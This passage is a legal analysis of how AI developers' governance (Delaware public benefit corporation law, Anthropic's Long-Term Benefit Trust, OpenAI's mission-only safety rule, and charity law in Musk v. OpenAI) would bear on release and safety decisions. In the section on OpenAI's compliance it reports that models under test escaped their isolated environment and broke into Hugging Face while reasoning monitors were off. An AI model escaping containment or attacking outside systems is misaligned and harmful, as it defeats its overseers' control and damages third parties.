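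The statute's wording supports Wachtell Lipton's reading. "Shall" is mandatory, and directors of ordinary corporations already had plenty of latitude without it. If a PBC's board approved a release without any director considering the public, the directors breached their duty, because they did not balance anything and would struggle to show that their decision was informed. If they considered the public but gave it very little weight, they almost certainly did not breach it. "Flexibility" is therefore a fair description of the directors' freedom over the outcome, but not over the process.

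Directors would pay almost nothing even for a clear breach. In 2020 Delaware's legislature rewrote section 365(c) so that a failure to balance, by directors with no conflict of interest, no longer counts as bad faith or disloyalty when a court decides whether an exculpation clause covers them or whether the company may pay their legal costs. This protection now applies unless the charter provides otherwise, whereas previously a company had to write it into its charter. Cook thought a plaintiff might conceivably show bad faith by proving that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance, but said section 365(c) seems to bar damages on that ground where the directors had no conflict.

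At a PBC with an exculpation clause, directors who forgot the mission entirely would owe no damages for it, though a stockholder could still seek an injunction. Section 365(c) expressly allows a company to use its charter to expose its directors to personal liability for ignoring the mission.

The 2020 changes also dealt with directors who own stock. These directors gain when the board favours profit over the public, so a plaintiff could argue that their shares give them a conflict of interest in every balancing decision. Section 365(c) blocks this argument unless the same shares would create a conflict at an ordinary company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of its directors, can therefore vote on a release however many shares he owns. The law is less clear when only some directors have a conflict. In a footnote, Cook left undecided whether "absence of a conflict" refers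 to the directors who made the decision or to the whole board.

### Reports to stockholders, and the Model Act

Section 366 requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must contain the board's objectives, the standards the board adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment. In effect, the board assesses its own performance by standards it chose. Unless the charter or bylaws require it, the company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it. The lack of a publication requirement matters little at a listed company, because anything sent to every stockholder soon becomes public.

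The choice of measure matters more. If a board adopted safety research's share of computing power as a standard, it would have to report a fall from 10% to 2%. If it counted published safety papers instead, the fall might not appear in the statement for years, and stockholders would have little reason to suspect it.

Many other states based their laws on the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, a template promoted to legislatures by B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies. It is more demanding than Delaware's statute because it requires a company to pursue a general benefit to society and the environment, assess itself against a third party's standard and publish a report every year. The template also creates a special lawsuit, the benefit enforcement proceeding, for claims that a company failed to pursue its benefit or that its directors failed to consider the people they should have.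 The court cannot award damages, but it can order the company to act. Stockholders with a large enough stake can bring the lawsuit, and so can any director. The company's articles can extend this right to other people.

Delaware has no equivalent. A stockholder there brings an ordinary fiduciary suit and relies on section 365(a). For AI, the most important part of the Model Act could be the power to extend the right to sue. A developer could use this power to let a university or a safety nonprofit sue it, though few companies are likely to do so. Unlike most stockholders, such a plaintiff would have a motive to challenge the early release.

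### Anthropic's mission, shares and trust

Anthropic's charter states its public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term ...". Both sides of an argument over the early release could quote it. The safety team would stress "responsible", while a director who wanted to launch could say that humanity benefits if a careful company stays ahead of careless ones. Cooley advises PBCs to define their benefit precisely, because directors can only balance interests they have identified, and Anthropic's wording is loose by that standard.

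In the October 2026 filing for its share offering, Anthropic told investors that it is "required to balance" the three interests, which is firmer wording than the "latitude" it described in its 2023 essay. In the filing, Anthropic also described the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a way to help ensure that it balances those interests responsibly.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
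| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |

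Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust because it did not think the public benefit corporation form was enough by itself. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside counsel to the company, describes a group of experts in AI and ethics whose power to elect directors would grow over time. By October 2026 the trust named four of the seven directors and could stop some company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report.

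One of those four seats was empty, however. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that month that the trust had filled three seats, Dario and Daniela Amodei held two, and an investors' director held one. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, so if the trust's three directors had voted for a costly delay and the other three against it, Dario Amodei could have decided the matter. Anthropic drew up a new charter for the offering, so this rule may no longer apply.

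With all the trust's seats filled, its directors could outvote the founders' side of the board on a delay, and the founders could not remove them for it. The founders also could not easily drop the mission. Since 2020, a PBC has not needed a supermajority of its stockholders to become an ordinary company, but Delaware's default rules require the board to approve a charter change before stockholders vote on it.

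The trust's position is weaker than this suggests, because others can overrule it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together have that power, and that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the filing, on a paper arguing that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. A trustee who knows this might hesitate before her directors blocked a launch that the founders and most employees wanted.

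OpenAI's history gives her another reason to hesitate. Its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and no court overruled the decision. Altman still returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

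### Who decides on a release

The board does not make most release decisions at Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) summarises the process described in the filing. Before each release, the Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access or withhold it from general use. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this work.

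Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessments are adequate and whether its plans for developing or deploying a model are acceptable. However, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds relatively little risk beyond what other companies' systems pose anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must explicitly approve the risk report.

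That exception would cover the early release if the directors accepted two weeks of testing because the rival's model would be just as dangerous and would be released regardless. The trustees would then have to approve the risk report too. The exception would not apply if the directors only wanted to avoid losing customers, even if the model and the tests were the same.

The arrangement could also leave the people who make the decision more exposed to liability than a board that only hears about it. Section 365(b) protects a "director", and section 365 never mentions officers. When Amodei approves a deployment plan as chief executive, he may not be able to rely on that protection, and Delaware does not let companies exculpate officers in derivative suits. The Responsible Scaling Officer, if not a director, has an even weaker claim to it. A court might well extend the protection to officers,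 for the same reasons that judges have sometimes applied the business judgment rule to them, but none appears to have done so yet.

### The case for and against so much leeway

Experts who spoke to the Associated Press before the offering thought that Anthropic had kept wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute. She expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly", and she worries that people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe whatever they are doing is good for humanity. Section 365(b) does not prevent that problem, because a well-informed director with no conflict of interest meets its conditions even if they wrongly believe that speed serves humanity.

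A company can also choose from many measures. Anthropic could judge itself by the diseases its models help to cure, by the attacks they did not assist, or by the 5% of its stock that it has pledged to a public benefit fund. A board with a bad record on one of these could emphasise another.

To explain to the AP why the leeway is useful, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, imagined that Twitter's directors had distrusted Elon Musk as the owner of a public forum. Musk offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, refusing would have breached their duties. A PBC's board could have turned him down. The MPower ruling supports his point about PBCs, since Cook held that their directors need not sell to the highest bidder.

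There is also a practical argument for deference. Only stockholders can enforce the balancing duty, so a stricter test would mostly help people with money at stake. Some might use it to defend the mission, but many more would probably use it to attack a board for spending too much on safety. Stricter review would do more for the public if people other than stockholders could sue, as the Model Act allows.

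### The three decisions at a PBC

The costly delay is easier to defend at a PBC than at an ordinary company. Directors could openly admit that the stockholders will never recover the $5 billion, which would be dangerous for an ordinary board after eBay v. Newmark. They would still have to discuss the loss, since the stockholders' financial interests are one of the three interests they must weigh, though OpenAI's charter departs from this on safety. If a board asked for an estimate of the loss, compared it with the harm the model might do and then voted for a six-month delay, its decision would be very hard to challenge. The waste test would not help a stockholder either, because the company got a safer launch for its money.

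Section 365(b) protects only decisions, so it would not cover directors who never discussed the safety budget cut. The claim against them would be for a failure of oversight, as at an ordinary company. Directors who voted for the cut would need to have learned what the lost research was for and whom it might have protected. Informed directors could choose 2%. They might even avoid liability for choosing zero, because the company could still use the chips for something else, which makes waste almost impossible to prove.

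PBC status could change the result in the early release. The directors might have studied the rival's launch and their own sales forecasts closely but not looked at the safety team's findings. At an ordinary company, they could argue that they knew enough about the business risks. At a PBC, they would have informed themselves about the stockholders but hardly at all about anyone the model might hurt, so they should lose the protection of section 365(b) unless a court adopts Cooley's reading of the MPower case. A stockholder who found out during the two weeks of testing could ask for an injunction delaying the launch until the board had read the safety team's report. The court would probably let the directors approve the same launch date once they had read the report and discussed it for an afternoon.

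## OpenAI's rule that directors weigh only the mission on safety

OpenAI Group PBC is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must normally balance the same three interests as Anthropic's directors. On safety and security issues, however, its charter allows them to consider only the company's mission, so a judge might have to determine whether they also considered money when they voted.

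### The text of the rule

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed for changes. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general that the nonprofit would stay in control. Not For Private Gain, a campaign run by lawyers, AI policy advocates and former OpenAI employees, replied that control was not enough. It argued that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty by default to put the mission above everything else, so OpenAI would have to write that duty into the new company's charter.

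The attorneys general obtained such a duty, but only for safety and security. On October 27, 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI's nonprofit agreed to a memorandum of understanding that lists the terms on which the state would not oppose the restructuring. Paragraph 8 describes a provision in the PBC's charter that requires the board "to consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues. The directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Delaware's attorney general issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, and its paragraph 6 has nearly the same wording. "Any other interest" is broad enough to exclude even the interests of customers and employees, which an ordinary PBC's board has to consider.

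The memorandum describes this provision as consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a charter limit the board's power to run the company. An investor might still object that a charter cannot remove the balancing that section 365 requires. The drafters seem to have expected this objection. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), reprints the charter, where the rule comes with the words "having considered the appropriate balance" of the three interests. Under that wording, the company did its balancing in advance and decided that the mission would always take priority on safety. No court appears to have ruled on whether this satisfies section 365.

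The charter also provides that directors who follow the rule have met their fiduciary duties, and it protects them and the officers from "any liability whatsoever" for complying or helping others to comply.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The OpenAI Foundation can also stop a release itself, through its board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require the PBC to reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The memorandum requires the Foundation and the PBC to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

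The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. The memorandum does not bar the committee's other members from the PBC's board. The mission-only rule applies to the committee's decisions as well as the board's.

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said its questions had also held up other models and that nobody had pushed back. The public does not know which models were involved or what worried the committee. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain said the committee has real power but may lack the will to use it.

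The committee can act without a plaintiff, a judge or proof that anyone breached a duty, which makes it far more useful than a lawsuit in the two weeks before an early release.

### What a judge would look for

A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI's directors should not have considered revenue at all in a safety decision. A judge can determine whether they did without deciding whether the model was safe, because the question is a factual one about the directors' reasons. At Anthropic, the weight directors gave to revenue would hardly matter if they were informed and had no conflict.

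Courts answer such questions regularly in other fields. In employment cases they decide whether an employer's stated reason for a dismissal hides discrimination. In Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), the US Supreme Court said that a federal agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider. Boards, unlike agencies, usually don't have to give their reasons publicly, so a plaintiff suing OpenAI's directors would need their minutes, slides and emails. If the directors were shown a slide on "revenue lost per week of testing" just before they voted to shorten the tests, it would be strong evidence that they had considered revenue.

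Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) therefore urged the attorneys general to require records, written at the time, showing that the committee had considered only the mission. Such records would help, but the company's lawyers know what a plaintiff would search for and can keep revenue out of the papers for a safety vote. The PBC's directors will still have seen the sales forecasts under another agenda item, and they cannot forget them. A judge would probably want evidence that the forecasts influenced the vote, even though the charter forbids directors to "consider" stockholders' interests at all.

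The directors would still get deference on much of the case. Whether a particular release benefits humanity is the kind of judgment that courts leave to directors, and the business judgment rule probably still covers it. Directors who honestly believed that two weeks of testing was best for humanity should win, no matter how many experts disagreed. But the judge would decide what the directors had considered. The judge would also decide what "safety and security issues" means without deferring to the board, because Delaware's courts read a charter much like a contract.

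A plaintiff who proved a breach might not recover much. Directors who break the rule usually do so to make the company money, so a stockholder suing on its behalf would have no loss to recover. The most likely remedy is a court order to decide again on proper grounds. If the release cost the company billions, the directors could be personally liable for damages. An exculpation clause does not cover bad faith, and the statutory protection for directors who fail to balance competing interests may not help those who knowingly broke a rule against balancing.

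### What counts as a safety issue

Neither attorney general's document defines "safety and security issues", except to include everything the committee does in that role. OpenAI has not published the contract with the committee, the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers, or its own reading of the phrase.

How long to test a model for help with biological weapons is clearly a safety issue, while the monthly price of a subscription is clearly a commercial one. A launch date involves both safety and profit, because a later date allows more testing but loses sales. Fried and Reiter expect safety and security issues to arise in many AI projects, which would often leave the directors free, or even obliged, to ignore profit. OpenAI could read the rule more narrowly by splitting the decision. The committee would decide whether the model was safe enough without seeing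 sales figures, and the board would then choose any later launch date on commercial grounds.

Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions in which money and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. For those decisions, the directors go back to balancing competing interests, and as The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* points out, much depends on how they do this in practice.

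The rule also binds only the board and the committee. An engineer deciding whether to shut down a suspicious test is not subject to the rule or to a director's duties, so she can give the deadline any weight she chooses. If the directors never hear of her decision, there is no vote of theirs for a court to review.

### How commercial reasons could come back

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". A director could argue that OpenAI can influence how AGI turns out only if it is among the leading developers. Staying in that group takes enormous numbers of chips, which the company pays for with revenue and investors' money. On this argument, a delay that costs OpenAI $5 billion damages the mission, so the director is entitled to consider that loss.

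The charter forbids directors to consider the stockholders' financial interests, but it does not clearly require them to ignore the company's own need for money as a means to the mission. OpenAI says its structure ensures that the mission and commercial success "advance together", but if they always did, the rule would make no difference.

The best answer to this argument is in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the PBC's corporate charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Under the memorandum, the PBC must publish these principles and use them to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain infers that the mission might sometimes require OpenAI not to compete. But the principles also include technical leadership, and the campaign concedes that the promise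 to stop competing and assist is not legally binding, because it is not in the corporate charter.

The mission's wording has also changed. Fried and Reiter give the 2019 version as building AGI "that is safe and benefits all of humanity". The PBC's charter leaves safety out of the mission and mentions safe development in a later sentence, about work the company "may also" support. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, said in Fortune (2026) that such changes signal that OpenAI puts profits ahead of safety. The changes probably have little legal effect, since a judge would be unlikely to accept that dangerous AGI benefits all of humanity, though keeping the word "safe" would have helped a plaintiff.

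A judge would probably test whether the directors sincerely believed the argument about staying among the leaders, without deciding whether it was right. The directors would be in a good position if a memo written before the vote explained that losing the revenue would mean fewer chips and therefore less influence over AGI. If the argument first appeared in their lawyers' brief, a judge might well conclude that the directors had simply wanted the sales.

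Besides its 26% stake in the PBC, the Foundation holds a warrant, a right to more shares that pays off if the PBC's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The Foundation is a stockholder, so the directors may not consider its gains in a safety decision, even though it would spend the money on charity. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant could still bias the committee towards speed.

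### Who could enforce it

The PBC's investors can sue over a breach of its charter, but few have reason to complain that the directors cared too much about profit. The Foundation could replace the directors or enforce its contract, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. The public has no rights under the memorandum, whose terms apply only to the state and OpenAI.

That leaves the attorneys general, who can act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties as directors of a charity, for example by releasing a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They can also enforce the agreements, and Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that both reserved the right to go to court. The memorandum entitles California to quarterly meetings with the PBC's senior staff, a right ordinary stockholders do not usually have. It also sends disputes to the Superior Court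 in San Francisco, so a California judge could be the first to interpret this part of a Delaware charter.

OpenAI would have one decent technical defence. In paragraph 8 it represented that the charter "contains a provision" with the rule, which is true, but it did not separately promise there that the directors would obey the rule. The state would reply that nobody negotiates for a rule the other side may ignore, and a judge would probably agree.

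Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the will, the means or the political influence to police the mission. California has at least been willing to sue OpenAI. The California Attorney General's November 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the PBC as defendants, although it relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law.

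### How OpenAI has kept the agreements

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI on 20 commitments. It found OpenAI compliant on five and presumed that it was compliant on eight more, for lack of public evidence either way. It judged three "potentially noncompliant", including the mission-only rule. The ratings that matter most for safety decisions were these:

| Commitment | Rating in September 2026 | Main reason |
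|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face attack and other incidents |
| The committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about two formal delays |
| The PBC gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of staff who help oversee the PBC |
| A majority of the PBC's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Several directors' companies do business with OpenAI |
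| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | OpenAI had until late October |

The first rating is based mainly on events in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. Its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

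This is good evidence that OpenAI handled a dangerous test badly, but much weaker evidence that anyone broke the mission-only rule. The rule forbids directors to consider money, but they can make mistakes without breaking it. Not For Private Gain acknowledges uncertainty about whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes. A court would need to know what the directors were told, whether they decided anything and, if so, what they considered.

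OpenAI does not appear to have published a direct reply to the assessment. It had already said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack, and the attack was one of its reasons for slowing work on Astra in August. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, but his description leaves out the nonprofit's most important safety function, the power to stop a release.

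OpenAI has since met one of its outstanding commitments. On September 9, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups would assess the company's models and safeguards from inside the company. Their findings could give the committee information that does not depend on the PBC's managers.

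### Whether the guardians could do too much

Most critics worry that OpenAI's directors will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter accept that they might, but argue that directors who don't answer to investors may also do too much. They call these directors "self-appointed mission guardians" because the directors choose their own successors and can override investors. Guardians can cause "double trouble" by hurting investors and also achieving the opposite of what they wanted.

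Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a board on which nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors and had primary responsibility for the company's social mission. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the board had Ben & Jerry's announce that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because the board objected to sales in the occupied territories. Several American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a short period, though it had also released disappointing results around then. The board's decision backfired a year later, when Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories.

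The other example is the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit arm, learned of the dismissal only minutes beforehand. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The board gave in after about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, later left to start competing companies.

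The investors had no obvious legal claim. OpenAI had warned them in writing that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and had advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The mission-only rule gives today's directors similar freedom on safety. If they dismissed a chief executive for hiding test results, they could argue strongly that this was a safety issue, and they would then have to ignore the investors' losses. They could still consider the threat of a mass resignation, because OpenAI could do little for its mission without researchers.

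Fried and Reiter's evidence is thin, as they partly acknowledge. They have only two cases, OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, and Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. They also argue that the Ben & Jerry's board went beyond the mission it was supposed to protect, which makes it a poor test of guardians who keep to their mission. The OpenAI case supports their opponents at least as well as it supports them. The directors had all the legal power they needed and still lost to the employees and investors, roughly as those opponents would predict. A 2025 Harvard Law Review note that Fried and Reiter cite concludes that drift towards profit may be "inevitable" at such companies.

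They don't expect another crisis soon. OpenAI has new directors, and its rivals have caught up, so the public would gain less if OpenAI alone held back. But they worry that nobody can know who will sit on the board in twenty years. Investors could do little in court about an overcautious board, because the charter protects directors who follow the mission. Holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the Foundation can dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months, but the Foundation chooses the replacements.

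### The three decisions at OpenAI

If OpenAI's board made the early release, the case would depend on why the directors wanted to match their rival. They would have broken the rule if they feared losing customers, because the length of safety testing is a safety issue under any interpretation. A fear that a careless rival would set the standards for everyone else would concern the mission. Most boards would have both reasons, though directors would probably mention customers more often in their emails. A judge who found a breach before the release could order a new vote without the sales forecasts, but the directors might then approve the same date on mission grounds. The Safety and Security Committee could instead insist on all eight weeks of testing.

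The safety budget cut is the hardest of the three to fit under the rule. Safety research's share of computing power sounds like a safety issue, but if the directors could never consider the revenue that the chips would earn elsewhere, they would struggle to justify giving customers any chips that the safety team wanted. A judge would probably avoid this result by reading "safety and security issues" narrowly or by accepting that the mission needs paying customers. The judge might then uphold a cut from 10% to 2%, unless the records showed that the directors had made it to please investors before a share sale. If executives made the cut without a board vote, the rule would not apply directly, but the committee could still object because it oversees the company's safety practices in developing models.

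OpenAI's directors would face less legal risk from the costly delay than any other company's. Once they had decided on safety grounds that the model was not ready, the charter would require them to ignore the $5 billion and protect them from liability for ignoring it. An investor would have to show that safety was a pretext, for instance because a director with a stake in a rival had pushed for the delay. An estimate of the lost revenue in the board papers would help Anthropic's directors prove that they had balanced all three interests, but at OpenAI it would suggest that the directors had considered something the charter forbids them to consider. An investor who wanted the $5 billion could hardly object to that, however.

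## Charity law and the Musk v. OpenAI case

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity. Courts defer to a charity's directors on how to pursue its purpose, much as they defer to business directors, but not if the directors abandon that purpose. In 2024 Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, accused OpenAI's leaders of roughly that. His suit is the closest a court has come to judging whether an AI company has kept to its mission, and it failed because he had waited too long to sue.

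### The Kirby family's foundation

The leading Delaware case is the state Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which began as a quarrel among four siblings over a charitable foundation their grandfather had endowed. The foundation's members elected its directors, as stockholders do at a company. Its charter required at least three members at all times, but one of the siblings, Fred Kirby, was the only member for eleven years. He then secretly appointed his wife and four children as members. When his siblings tried to force out the new members, those members removed the siblings from the board.

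The siblings sued, and Delaware's attorney general, Charles Oberly, joined the suit on behalf of the public. He also challenged a share swap between the foundation and Alleghany, a company that Fred chaired. All four directors who approved the swap for the foundation owned large blocks of Alleghany stock.

The court wrote that judges cannot "second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions" at a charity, any more than at a business. But it added that those who control a charity have a "special duty" to advance its goals and protect its assets. An action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is beyond the charity's legal powers, or ultra vires. An ordinary company seldom exceeds its powers in this way because its charter usually lets it pursue any lawful business.

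A judge decides for herself whether such a threat exists, but Oberly suggests that it has to be serious. Fred had broken the charter for eleven years and deceived his siblings, but the court left him in charge because the foundation had not suffered. Its assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million under his management. The court also upheld the share swap under the entire fairness test, although the foundation had never hired a banker to assess the price. The directors accused of breaching their special duty therefore won, despite the court's stern words about that duty.

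Oberly wanted the court to apply trust law, which bars trustees from almost all self-dealing. The court refused, reasoning that a founder who sets up a charitable corporation rather than a trust has chosen the more flexible rules of corporate law. OpenAI's founders also chose a charitable corporation in 2015.

### California's rules for charities

Delaware law would normally govern the duties of the Foundation's directors, but OpenAI operates from California, and its opponents have argued that California law should apply.

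Section 5231 of California's Corporations Code requires a charity's directors to act in good faith, in what they believe are the charity's best interests, and with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, including reasonable inquiry. They may rely on reports from staff and experts. If they meet this standard, they owe no damages, even when their actions defeat the charity's purpose. But the protection covers only personal liability, so a court could still order them to stop such actions.

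Section 5142 provides for such orders. It allows suits over a breach of charitable trust, which means using assets for something other than the charitable purpose they are dedicated to. The court can stop the breach, correct it or award damages. Those who can sue are the charity and its members, directors and officers, the attorney general, anyone the attorney general authorises to sue (a "relator"), and people with a contractual or property interest in the assets. Section 5233, which covers directors who deal with their own charity, has a shorter list of plaintiffs.

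### Whether obedience is a separate duty

Some lawyers say that a charity's directors owe a fiduciary duty of obedience to its purpose, in addition to the duties of care and loyalty. Modern Healthcare (2006) explains that this duty came from trust law, which requires a trustee to follow the trust's terms strictly. Directors can breach it even if they were careful, had no conflict of interest and satisfied the business judgment rule. The article cites a Georgia Supreme Court ruling that reversed a board's otherwise proper decision on this ground.

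Other lawyers think the existing duties are enough. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many judges, treats faithfulness to a charity's purpose as part of the duty of loyalty. Delaware gets much the same result from the limits on a charity's powers. Which duty applies could still affect a close case. Directors accused of disloyalty can answer that they sincerely thought they were serving the mission. Under a duty of obedience, a judge can compare what they did with the charter, regardless of what they thought.

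In a 1999 New York case, for example, the board of the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital wanted to sell the hospital and spend the money on outpatient clinics. New York law required a judge to approve the sale. The directors saw the clinics as another way to treat patients, but the judge thought the plan changed the hospital's purpose and refused the sale.

### Selling products to pay for research

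By 2017 OpenAI's founders doubted that donations could pay for artificial general intelligence. In March 2019 the charity announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, whose investors could earn capped returns. The charity then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary, according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

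In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's lawyers described its use of a for-profit subsidiary as a change in how it pursued its mission. They wrote that GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier, and that without investors OpenAI would have fallen behind companies with no charitable mission. The charity kept control of the subsidiary and, in return for its assets, received a stake of equal value, according to an independent valuation. The lawyers compared OpenAI with Mozilla, a nonprofit that owns the company behind the Firefox browser.

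The charity's founding documents support this argument. Its specific purpose, as they state it, is to fund the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology, and selling a product is one way to distribute the technology. The charity also promised in these documents to release technology as open source, free for anyone to use and modify, but only "when applicable".

The same documents state that the charity is not organised "for the private gain of any person", which is harder to reconcile with the 2019 terms. Investors and employees could take more than $250 billion before the charity received its share of what was left. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and got an exclusive one-year licence to sell one of the models, which OpenAI could not make open source during that year. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, wrote in his private notes in 2017 that "it would be nice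 to be making the billions".

A judge would probably still have accepted the 2019 move as a choice about how to pursue the mission, because the charity kept control and received something of value for its assets. In Oberly, the court allowed the foundation to exchange stock that made up about 80% of its assets, since it continued the same charitable work. Brockman's notes help a plaintiff more on conflict of interest. If the people who approved the transfer expected to profit from it, they would have to prove that it was fair to the charity. A judge could then examine the price without deciding what the mission required.

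OpenAI's plan of December 2024 was much closer to an abandonment, because the charity would have given up control of the business in exchange for shares. The Not For Private Gain campaign based its case against the plan on Oberly. Its open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), argued that no amount of money could advance the charity's purpose as much as control over a leading AI company. The plan would also have replaced a duty to the public, enforceable by two attorneys general, with a balancing duty enforceable only by stockholders. OpenAI's directors might have replied that a very rich charity could also do a great deal for humanity. The directors of the New York hospital had made much the same argument about their clinics. No court had to decide between these arguments, because the attorneys general negotiated terms that kept the charity in control.

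### Musk's claims

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including the rent on its offices. He left the board in February 2018, and in 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Brockman and Sam Altman in federal court in California. An amended complaint in November added Microsoft as a defendant and xAI as a plaintiff, and raised the number of claims to twenty-six.

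The central claim was breach of charitable trust. Musk said he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaking both conditions and getting rich as a result. By the time of the trial, he wanted both men removed and up to $134 billion in what he called ill-gotten gains (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026).

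The claim avoided much of the usual deference. The business judgment rule protects decisions that directors have the power to make, and Musk argued that the terms of his gifts denied them the power to make this one. But he had to prove those terms, and he had never signed a gift agreement.

### The ruling of March 2025

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company until the trial. The plaintiffs had to show that they were likely to win, that without it they would suffer harm no later judgment could repair, and that an injunction would be fair and in the public interest. Gonzalez Rogers refused on March 4, 2025, for reasons given in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

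Musk relied mainly on emails. In September 2017 he told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Gonzalez Rogers found such exchanges "highly suggestive" but not enough to show that Musk would probably win. There was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself, and she called his chances on this claim "a toss-up".

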